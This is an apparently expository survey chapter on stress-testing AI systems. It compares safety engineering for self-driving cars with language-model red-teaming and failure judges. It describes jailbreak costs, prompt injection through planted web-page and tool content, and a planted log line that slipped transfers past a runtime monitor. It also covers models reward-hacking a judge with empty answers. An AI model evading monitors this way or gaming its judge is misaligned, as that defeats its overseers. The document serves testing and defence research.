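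A failure in a role-play may have no single cause. Suppose a user and a model write a detective story, and forty messages later the detective is explaining how to make a real poison. Under ISO 21448, triggering conditions can build up gradually, so a drift that nobody planned counts as a natural trigger. The transcript could look just like an attack, because many multi-turn attacks also open with harmless messages. A tester can distinguish the two by writing down the simulated user's goal in advance. The test is for natural drift if the simulated user chooses each message to continue the plot, and it is an attack if the aim is to bring the model's replies closer to harm.

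A user who rephrases after refusals is harder to classify, because innocent people do this too. A nurse whose question about a maximum dose is wrongly refused will try other wordings. The likelihood of a harmful reply also depends on how many times people try, as well as on what they write. According to *Forecasting Rare LLM Behaviors* (2025), jailbreaks that seem ineffective produce harmful replies if the tester samples enough times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in 100 attempts is 63%.

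When someone plants an instruction in a web page, the attacker and the user are different people. The user asks an agent to summarise the page, not knowing that its author has hidden a command in it. The input as a whole is an attack even though the user's request is ordinary. The same kind of failure has a natural trigger if an agent reads an installation guide and wrongly carries out a step meant for human readers. A planted instruction is a bit like the doctored sign, since one page can affect every agent that reads it.

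### Should testers rank failures by likelihood?

Most-likely failure analysis assumes that a probable failure deserves more attention than an improbable one. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Developers can't repair everything at once, so they should start with the failures that would do the most harm in use.
2. The expected harm from a failing input is the number of times it arrives, multiplied by the chance that the system fails on it and the harm that each failure does.
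3. Testers can estimate how often the input will arrive.
4. This frequency doesn't depend on whether the system fails on the input.

If all four hold, testers should rank failures by likelihood and severity together. The first two are hard to dispute. The usage studies show that the frequency of a particular message is difficult to estimate, but rough estimates for broad groups of messages may be good enough to rank natural triggers.

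The security objection concerns the fourth premise. *Attack Feasibility*, itemis' glossary entry on ISO/SAE 21434, explains that security ratings don't use probabilities of occurrence because attackers "choose the path with the least effort". Suppose a model receives a billion messages a day and some odd string of characters would occur naturally once in a trillion messages, or about once every three years. If the string turns out to defeat the model's safeguards and someone posts it online, it might arrive a thousand times a day, so the failure itself would have made the input a million times more common.

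Some evidence suggests that the objection matters in practice. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses a simple model of which words tend to follow each other to measure the perplexity of attacks, or how improbable their text is. The most effective attacks had much higher perplexity than real text, so a search that ranked failures by likelihood would put them near the bottom. The *ASTPrompter* paper, which argues for likely prompts, accepts that ignoring perplexity may be useful for finding worst-case attacks on safety-trained models.

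Likelihood can still matter to an attacker because of the filters that the attacks in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* are meant to get past. But a filter only sets a limit, and a very rare message within that limit gets through as easily as a common one, so the tester has no reason to rank the common one higher.

### Modelling the attacker's effort

The objection rules out natural frequency as a measure for attacks, but attackers also have limited time, skill and access, and ISO/SAE 21434 uses these limits to rate how feasible an attack is. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes the standard's four-level scale, which runs from high feasibility for attacks that take little effort to very low feasibility for those that take a great deal. The level can be set using five factors: the time needed, the attacker's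 expertise, their knowledge of the target, their window of opportunity and their equipment. Most of these have clear equivalents for language models. For example, the window of opportunity might be the number of attempts an attacker can make before losing their account.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a risk estimate. It considers a novice attacker with less than $30,000. The developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long each success takes. If a red-teamer does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account to the recorded time. The developer then combines the results with expert estimates of how long novices are willing to keep trying and how likely they are to succeed after a given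 time.

For example, suppose that 100 novices a year attempt some large-scale harm with the model's help. Ninety give up after a month and ten after six months. Without safeguards, 5% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, which gives 6.5 successes a year. If safeguards slow everyone down and the rates fall to 0.5% and 15%, the total drops to 1.95. The ten persistent attackers account for 77% of those successes. Clymer and colleagues also subtract the successes that would have happened without the model, since only the additional ones are due to the model.

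Estimates of attacker effort can quickly become outdated. The first attacker may need weeks to find a jailbreak, but once it is published, others can copy it in a minute. Clymer and colleagues try to address this by having the red team monitor social media and black markets after release, and by having the developer buy jailbreaks before novices can afford them. Their model also leaves out experts and well-funded groups, so its estimates apply only to the kind of attacker it describes.

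Effort is at least measurable. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per goal by the attack success rate (ASR) to get the expected effort per successful attack. An attack that spends 30 queries per goal and succeeds 60% of the time needs an average of 50 queries per success, while one that spends 2 queries and succeeds 20% of the time needs 10. The first looks three times as good by success rate alone, but an attacker with many possible targets would prefer the second. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) similarly gives a successful attack a lower score the more steps it took.

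Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Their July 2026 estimates were about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound for those models. The tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and an attacker who used them might pay less.

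Expert red-teamers have had more success. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time needed also depends on what the attacker wants. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single time estimate for a whole model can therefore be badly misleading.

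Limited access can go into the search itself. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, model an attack on a self-driving car as a Markov decision process, as adaptive stress testing (AST) does. In each state s, the attacker picks the action a† that they want the car to take. With probability α the attack works. Otherwise the car does what it would normally have done:

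P(next action = a) = α · 1{a = a†} + (1 − α) · P(a | s)

Because α depends on the state and the action, the model can represent a camera as easier to fool than an emergency radio. The best attack also depends on how the car normally behaves. One fake obstacle will help to stop a car that tends to brake for obstacles, but if the car tends to drive around them, the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes. This is early work with invented numbers, but it shows that an attack model may still need the natural probabilities P(a | s).

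### A search objective for each kind

For natural triggers, most-likely failure analysis is a good fit once it takes account of harm:

maximise p(x) × h(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Here h(x) is the harm the failure would cause. For foreseeable misuse the formula can stay the same, but p(x) has to describe how people use the system outside its intended purpose. Logs of intended use contain too few examples of this. The bank from the previous section might study what customers ask its bot besides banking questions. It should also test whether the bot detects the misuse, since ISO 21448 treats a failure to detect or prevent foreseeable misuse as an insufficiency too.

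For attacks, the tester can replace likelihood with effort:

minimise k(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

where k(x) is the effort that a particular attacker would need to find x and get it to the system. The search's own cost gives a rough estimate of k(x) if attackers have similar tools. For the most severe harms, plain falsification may be the better choice, because a developer who can't tolerate a single success shouldn't rely on attackers giving up.

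### Studies of ordinary use

Several recent studies search specifically for natural triggers. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, excluding both harmful requests and planted instructions. Their program, AutoElicit, starts with a harmless task and identifies a harm that could plausibly occur during it. It then makes small changes to the wording, runs the agent and revises the wording based on the result, while checking that the request remains realistic and benign. In one case, an agent asked to create an account with limited access weakened the login security of the whole machine.

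AutoElicit produced harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku for up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks. This is how often a determined search succeeded, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. Jones and colleagues left out plain mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", because they expect more capable models to make fewer of them. A SOTIF engineer would count such mistakes because the user still loses the file.

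In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of question instead of single prompts. One model, trained on real user queries, proposes a category, and another writes realistic questions in it. The category's score depends on how badly the target model's replies violate a principle, such as not being sexist, and a filter penalises questions that ask for bad behaviour. The search found failures in seven models with fewer queries than random sampling needed. For example, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to draw claims of AI supremacy when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

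Testers can rank categories by likelihood because they can count how many logged questions fall into each one. Hardly any exact wording occurs often enough to count. But the score doesn't include that count, so a high-scoring category could still be rare.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, each triggered by a single message. Some are merely odd, such as a reply in Russian to an English question about ethics, while others encourage self-harm. By sampling many replies to the same prompts, the researchers found that some behaviours occur 1% of the time and others almost always. These rates assume that someone has sent the prompt, and the catalogue has no figures for how often people send such prompts.

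### Real jailbreak attempts

If attackers have limited effort and skill, their messages should show it. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected 2.2 million conversations from public chatbot logs, a chat-sharing site and two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They labelled 110,229 of these as jailbreak attempts, of which 36,288 succeeded. They then compared a sample of the attempts with normal conversations on measures such as vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was to a small language model.

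The differences between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations were mostly negligible. The largest was in length, with an effect size of 0.20, which means that a randomly chosen jailbreak is longer than a randomly chosen normal conversation about 60% of the time. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in predictability, which is surprising given the finding that the most effective automated attacks are much less probable than real text. The people in these logs mostly wrote ordinary-looking messages, so a perplexity filter would do little to stop them.

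The labels are crude, though. Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak by its outcome, regardless of the user's intent. In practice, they counted an attempt whenever a classifier rated the user's text as toxic, and a success if it also rated the reply as toxic. An angry user who swears at the model therefore counts as attempting a jailbreak, while someone who politely asks for help with a weapon may count as normal. Skilled attackers are also unlikely to work where their conversations are logged publicly.

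Creo and colleagues conclude that human ingenuity limits how complex attacks get in practice, but warn that people could copy more sophisticated ones from published research. Automation weakens this limit further, because an attacker with an inexpensive program like AutoRISE can use sophisticated attacks without having the ingenuity to devise them.

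## How a test decides that the system has failed

A search for natural triggers and a search for attacks both need a failure oracle, which is the rule, program or person that decides whether a test run counts as a failure. In driving, the oracle is usually a formula that a program evaluates on the simulator's record of the run. This evaluation is free of error, although the formula may describe the wrong thing. For language models, the oracle is usually another model. The judging model makes errors, which a search can find and exploit.

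### A formula for two aircraft

Engineers often write such formulas in signal temporal logic, the language that Dreossi and colleagues used for their braking property. An example from Corso and colleagues concerns two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once. With h for the horizontal distance and v for the vertical distance, the property is

G ¬(h < 500 ∧ v < 100)

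G again means "at all times", while ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". To get the robustness value of a run, a program replaces each part of the formula with arithmetic:

- a comparison such as h < 500 becomes its margin, 500 − h
- "not" reverses the sign
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger
- "at all times" takes the smallest value over the whole run

For the two aircraft this works out as

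robustness = minimum over time of max(h − 500, v − 100)

The formula uses the larger margin because the aircraft are safe if either distance is large enough. Suppose the simulator records three moments:

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | h − 500 | v − 100 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ft | 50 ft | 300 | −50 | 300 |
| 600 ft | 120 ft | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 520 ft | 90 ft | 20 | −10 | 20 |

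The robustness value is 20, so the run passes with 20 feet to spare. If the last horizontal distance had been 480 feet, the margins would have been −20 and −10, and the robustness value would have been −10. The run would then count as a failure. Another 10 feet of vertical distance would have prevented it. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) similarly describes the value of a passing run as how far one can perturb the run before it breaks the property.

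This number can guide the search, just as miss distance can. If two runs pass with values of 100 and 20, the search continues from the second. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes the usual procedure, called hill climbing. The program picks an input based on the values that earlier inputs produced, runs it, and repeats until a value falls below zero or the budget runs out.

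A language model can also propose the inputs. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the model receives the earlier inputs, their robustness values, and the critical time, the moment that determines the value (the third one in the table). Telling the model what the system was doing at that moment improved the search.

### Where robustness values mislead

Robustness values work less well when a formula mixes quantities on very different scales. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The robustness value at each moment is max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20). At 3,000 rpm the first term is 1,000 and the second is at most in the low hundreds, so changes in speed have no effect on the result. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the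 first term sixty times larger. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the two parts as separate targets and learn during the search which one is worth pursuing.

Rescaling the variables can also mislead, although it seems simpler. In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), naive scaling gives a run a value of 0.02, which looks like a near-failure even though the car's speed was far from its limit.

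Flat regions in the robustness value are another problem. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) describes a property that depends on which of four gears a car is in. Because the gear changes in whole steps, small changes to the input leave the robustness value the same, and a standard optimiser stops almost at once. On another property, which did not involve gears, the optimiser found a failure in 12 of 50 attempts. When a clause about speed was added, it found none, although the same failing input still broke the property. The small speed margins probably hid the larger engine margins. Ernst and Fejlek's alternative ignores robustness and looks for inputs that produce outputs unlike those seen so far.

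A car can also satisfy a formula while doing something dangerous. Many driving tests check only whether the car leaves its lane. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) show one car that drives through a red light and another that drives over a speed bump at 50 km/h without slowing down. Both pass this check. In their study, 50 people watched simulated drives, many of them through a virtual reality headset. How safe a drive seemed depended partly on whether there were obstacles and whether the participants could control the speed, neither of which the lane check measures.

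Engineers can add a rule about red lights, but only after somebody thinks of it. They also have to choose the thresholds. The braking property from Dreossi and colleagues forbids a distance of zero, but they also discuss a version that requires more than 5 metres. A car that stops 3 metres short passes the first and fails the second. (A collision that no driver could have avoided fails both.)

### What a learned judge measures

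Nobody has a formula for deciding whether a reply would help someone commit a crime, so language-model testers use other models, called judges, to decide. Some judges, such as Llama Guard, are classifiers trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Others are general-purpose models given written instructions. A judge's input includes the message and the reply, and sometimes the whole conversation and a scoring guide.

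The scores take several forms. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a moderation classifier that scores several categories of harm, and counted an attack as a success if the highest score was above 0.5. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues asked three frontier models to rate replies from 1 (hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied Jev, a commercial judge that answers a single yes-or-no question by returning the probability of "yes". The question they used was whether the reply meaningfully helps cause harm.

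This probability measures confidence that a reply is harmful and doesn't directly measure how severe the harm is. A reply that scores 0.95 may be an obvious but minor insult, while one that scores 0.6 may contain half of a dangerous recipe. The score is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that people would label about 80% of the replies that score 0.8 as harmful. Jev's average calibration error on one human-labelled test set was 0.014, compared with 0.049 for Llama Guard 3. But a score that is calibrated on one test set may not be calibrated on the replies that an attack produces.

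| | Temporal-logic formula | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Exact for the property as written | Makes errors, at rates that vary with the target and the attack |
| Graded feedback | Distance from a violation, often in physical units | Confidence in a label, or a rating |
| Context | Only the signals named in the formula | The meaning of the text, but often not who will read it |
| Exploitation | Gaps between the property and the real harm | The same gaps, plus the judge's own errors |

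The judge's main advantage is that it can take meaning into account. But the *ASTPrompter* paper acknowledges that its judge, Llama Guard 3, evaluates only the text, although harm also depends on the culture, the deployment and the reader.

### How often judges agree with people

Several recent studies report that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The studies often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

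| Study | Human-labelled sample | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) | 25 cases for each of two agents | kappa 0.72 and 0.82 | not reported |
| *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | 90 replies | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| *Chain of Risk* (2026) | 80 examples | kappa 0.74 for final replies | no higher than with the judges |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much worse results with a far larger sample. It collected 6,642 human labels for replies that five attack methods had drawn from four open-weight models, then tested four widely used judges. On a balanced subset, many judges were about as accurate as guessing, which would be right half the time. With unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for replies from Gemma-27B. Another judge, JailJudge, had an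 AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With values this low, no choice of threshold would have made JailJudge reliable on these replies.

Part of the contrast comes from how the sample was built. To save labour, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of a target's replies. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to apparent successes, which are the replies that a red-teaming search returns.

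Judges also disagree with each other. The three frontier models that Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues used gave the same rating in only 41% to 60% of cases, depending on the pair. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal was hard or soft, and all three models agreed on each of the four successful attacks, though four is a very small sample. The disagreement is therefore less of a problem for counting jailbreaks than for a search guided by the ratings, where the difference between a 1 and a 2 may be noise.

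Agreement on a small sample can also overstate how good a judge is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge reached 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 code directories used to tune its instructions, but 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories.

### Ten real failures among 10,000 replies

Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose a search produces 10,000 replies, of which 10 are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful replies (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

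- Real failures flagged: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Harmless replies flagged: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

The judge flags about 209 replies, but only 9 (4.3%) are real failures. The reported attack success rate is therefore 2.1%, about twenty times the true rate of 0.1%. If 3,000 of the replies had been harmful, the same judge would have flagged 2,840, and 95% of those flags would have been correct. So a judge that works well on a model that often produces harmful replies can become nearly useless as developers make the model safer.

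*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the flagged share with the judge's error rates, which testers estimate from a human-labelled set. The correction is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here it gives (0.02088 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.001, which is correct. But the result depends on knowing the false-positive rate very precisely. If the rate were 2.1% and the testers used 2%, they would get 0.0021, more than double the true value. Estimating a 2% rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires nearly 20,000 labelled harmless replies, more than the search itself produced.

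The error rates also differ between targets, as the HarmBench judge's results for Llama and Gemma suggest. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one labelled set to correct the results of several models unless testers can justify doing so.

### Searches that exploit the judge

The example assumes that the search doesn't affect the judge's error rate. But a search that keeps whatever the judge scores highly will also keep the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly flags harmless crime stories half the time, and the attacker learns to elicit such stories in 1,000 of its 10,000 attempts. The judge then flags about 689 replies, which more than triples the reported success rate, but the number of real failures among them is still 9.

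Trying many times has a similar effect even if the attack doesn't learn from earlier attempts. If the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply, 100 such replies have an 87% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern in Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 random variations of a request and counts a success if the judge flags any reply. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. Across several attacks, human raters didn't consistently find replies more harmful after further optimisation.

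The same problem can affect a benchmark. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, used Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini to select attack conversations, then used the same two judges to score the finished collection. Its success rate against GPT-4.1-mini was 34.6% higher than that of the next-best collection. Some of this advantage could come from conversations that the two judges wrongly counted as successes, and measuring how much would require a judge that wasn't used in the selection.

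Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's errors a model learns to exploit first. They trained a small model on maths problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judges sometimes accepted empty answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it, and called the result exposure. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to cheat, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was the first exploited in only 6 of those runs.

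Cheating occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare and an accepted trick stood out from the other attempts. An attacker facing a well-defended language model could be in the same position, since real successes are rare there too. The parallel isn't exact, because the maths model wrote the text that the judge read, while an attacker can influence that text only through the target. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the cheating patterns in the training data, because the model hardly ever produced them on its own. Still, the result suggests testing a judge on the replies that an attacker draws from the target, as well as on a fixed list of tricky cases.

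When a developer uses a judge to train the target to be safer, the dangerous errors are the harmful replies that the judge passes. The judge Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies in a human-labelled set and confidently flagged no harmless ones. When Lee, Moon and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harm it confidently missed fell in all 11 runs, as measured by their main reference judge. When they reduced the probability to a yes or no, that amount rose in both runs. A graded score seems harder to exploit than a binary one, at least for this judge.

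### Second judges, human checks and verifiable outcomes

A second judge would remove most of the false alarms if its errors were independent of the first judge's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 8 of the 9 real failures and only 4 of the 200 false alarms, so two-thirds of the replies that both judges flagged would be real failures. If it repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, about 100 would remain, and only about 7% of the replies that both judges flagged would be real failures.

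Measurements suggest that judges tend to make the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed. If their errors were independent, it would have missed about 3. Lee, Moon and colleagues gave several stronger judges 10 harmful replies from training that Jev had confidently passed, and none caught more than one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

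Human checks are more reliable. A person could read the 209 flagged replies in perhaps a day and would identify the 9 real failures. They wouldn't find the one that the judge missed, so testers should also read a random sample of unflagged replies, although failures are so rare that even a large sample will probably contain none. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first, because a single flagged reply from an attack like Best-of-N is weak evidence.

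In tool environments, a program can check the consequences of an agent's actions, so no judge has to interpret the agent's words. AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle tasks such as banking and email, plants instructions in the material that an agent reads and records whether the agent carried out the planted task. This check is nearly as exact as one in a driving simulator but, like the simulator's, covers only the outcomes that somebody specified. The environment also has to be isolated. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early runs in which agents could read files containing the results of earlier evaluations.

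### Temporal logic for agents' action logs

An agent's log is a sequence of tool calls, so testers can write temporal-logic properties for it much as engineers do for a drive. In driving, one formula can serve both to search for scenarios and to check recorded logs, as *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) points out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for verifying agents. One of its examples is

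G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access)

which forbids access to data whenever the agent isn't authenticated.

Such properties can catch failures that don't show in the final answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares two runs in which an agent gives the same correct answer to a question about a program, once after searching and reading the files and once without looking anything up. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) checks similar properties on the logs of agents that use real tools, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) adds conditions on the state of the tools.

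Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues ran the largest test on existing logs in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The program evaluated the formulas correctly, but AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, because the user gets no turn after the first message. Every payment therefore counted as unapproved, and the rules did no more than a list of risky actions would.

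A more specific rule worked better. It flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with the general rule on payments, it cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, though detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. But an attacker can defeat even an exact formula by writing false data into the log it checks. One planted line that looked like an account record got 94% of the previously flagged transfers past the rule. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to count a recipient as known only if a lookup made by the agent itself had returned it. This stopped the planted line from working and left detection unchanged.

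Better logs would help. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, 52.5% of the runs contain the user's permission before the agent changes anything. Formulas help much less when the harm lies in the text itself. On R-Judge, a set of agent records whose unsafe cases mostly involve things like misinformation or leaked private details, the five rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records. *MENTOR* (2026) has a language model translate text into events that the formulas can use, but this brings back a learned component that can make mistakes.

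Most of these properties also give a search little guidance, because an approval either occurred or didn't, which is the gear problem again. Some rules do have a natural margin. For a rule against unapproved transfers above $1,000, the score could be 1,000 minus the amount, so an unapproved transfer of $900 would score 100. But an agent that refuses to transfer anything would get the same score whatever the attacker wrote. A reasonable compromise is to use a learned judge to guide the search and the log to determine what counts as a failure. The judge's errors would then waste some of the search's budget and perhaps steer it away from real failures, but they wouldn't add false failures to the count.

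## Finding different failures instead of one failure many times

Even with a perfect failure oracle, a search can still return the same failure a thousand times if its objective counts only successes. Suppose an attacker has found two prompts, one that draws a harmful reply 95% of the time and another that does so 90% of the time. If the attacker sends only the first, its average reward is 0.95. If it alternates between them, the average falls to 0.925. Training gradually removes variety because it lowers the average reward. The attacker also learns mostly from prompts it already writes, and these come to resemble its early successes.

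*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* reports an extreme case of an attacker repeating one failure. The attacker, trained with a basic reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE, got toxic replies from the small model Gemma-2b-it with 98.45% of its prompts, but the prompts were almost identical. When tested on ten other models, 90.81% of them worked on a Mistral model and none worked on the other nine. This happened even though the reward included a penalty for moving away from ordinary language. In theory, the best attacker under such a penalty spreads its attempts over many prompts, but training did not produce such an attacker.

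### Responsibility and dissimilarity in driving

Plain adaptive stress testing (AST) has the same problem. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that it tends to return crashes the car could not have avoided and to repeat the same type of crash. They reused the pedestrian crossing from the earlier AST experiments and changed the reward in two separate ways.

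One change takes account of who is responsible. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that calculates safe distances from speeds, reaction times and braking limits. When two road users get too close both lengthways and sideways, the rules define a proper response, such as braking at a minimum rate. Let f be the share of time steps in which the car's response was improper. A collision now counts as a failure only if f exceeds a set limit, and f replaces the miss distance in the score for all other runs. (The printed formula subtracts f, which would steer the search towards proper driving. The text describes the opposite, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

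Corso and colleagues trained an adversary with each reward and drew 1,000 runs from each adversary. With the plain reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the RSS reward, the car responded improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one of these, sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian in front of it.

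The other change rewards dissimilar paths. The program cuts each path into n segments, finds the centre c of each segment and calculates

D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) Σ ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖

which is the average distance between two paths. In plain AST every collision earns the same reward, 0. Here a collision earns γ times its average distance D from the best failures found so far, where γ sets how much variety is worth. The test scene had two cars and two pedestrians, and each search returned 25 failures.

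| Type of failure | Plain reward | Reward for dissimilar paths |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian gets too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows the lead car too closely | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures may reveal weaknesses in the driving program. But pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures, because a path can be far from all the others and still end in an unavoidable crash. Corso and colleagues did not combine the two rewards and left that to future work.

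### Three meanings of "different"

Two failures of a language model can differ in wording, kind of harm, or underlying cause, meaning what the developer would have to change to prevent them.

Variety in wording is easier to measure than variety in kinds of harm or in causes. A common metric, Self-BLEU, measures how many words and short phrases each prompt shares with the rest of the set. Another metric, the average distance between the prompts' embeddings, also reflects differences in meaning. Measuring variety in kinds of harm requires a list of categories and a classifier that assigns each reply to one. There is no standard metric for variety in causes.

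Failures from differently worded prompts can share one cause. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives three prompts from an attacker that was supposed to produce diverse ones, and all three asked how to find out where someone lives. Even different kinds of harm can have the same cause. If a model stops refusing harmful requests whenever they are part of a story, then requests for a burglary scene, a forgery scene and a poisoning scene will produce three kinds of harm, and better training on fiction could fix all three.

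Similarly worded prompts can also fail for different reasons. A medical assistant might wrongly answer both "Can I take ibuprofen with my heart tablets?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with my sleeping tablets?", the first because its training data contained outdated advice and the second because a lookup tool returned the entry for another drug. The first failure has to be fixed with new data and the second by repairing the tool, but a filter that removes similar prompts would probably discard one of them as a duplicate.

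*T-MAP* (2026), which attacks agents that use tools, shows that how diverse a method's attacks appear depends on the metric. It counted the distinct sequences of tool calls that led to a successful attack. Four simpler methods had the same average embedding similarity, 0.52, but their counts ranged from 1.2 to 12.8 per environment. The paper's own method reached 21.8, with a similarity of 0.47. The count partly reflects how often a method succeeds. Still, a tool sequence is probably closer to the cause of a failure than the wording, because it records what the agent did.

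### An archive of cells

Quality-diversity search keeps the best example of each of many kinds instead of a single best example overall. Its most common algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the examples in a grid called an archive. Red-teamers usually put categories of harm on one side of the grid and attack styles, such as role play or slang, on the other. The search then works as follows:

1. Put seed prompts into some of the cells.
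2. Pick a stored prompt and a cell to aim for.
3. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to suit that cell. This is the mutation.
4. Send the new prompt to the target and let a judge score the reply.
5. Store the new prompt if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the prompt already there. Otherwise discard it.

Each prompt competes only with others in its own cell, so a very successful role play about fraud can't displace a weaker slang prompt about self-harm the way it would in an ordinary optimiser.

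*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changed the last step by keeping every prompt for which the judge's probability of an unsafe reply exceeds 0.6, so one cell can hold many prompts. Against Ministral-8B, it collected 10,418 prompts on average, while Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method that keeps one prompt per cell, collected 100. For a fairer comparison, Dang and colleagues also tested a version that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. On Gemma-2-9B with one set of seeds, its attack success rate was 89.04%, compared with 2.84% for Rainbow Teaming. Results were weaker on newer commercial models. On GPT-4.1 Nano, RainbowPlus succeeded on 6.0% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 20.5% for an older method.

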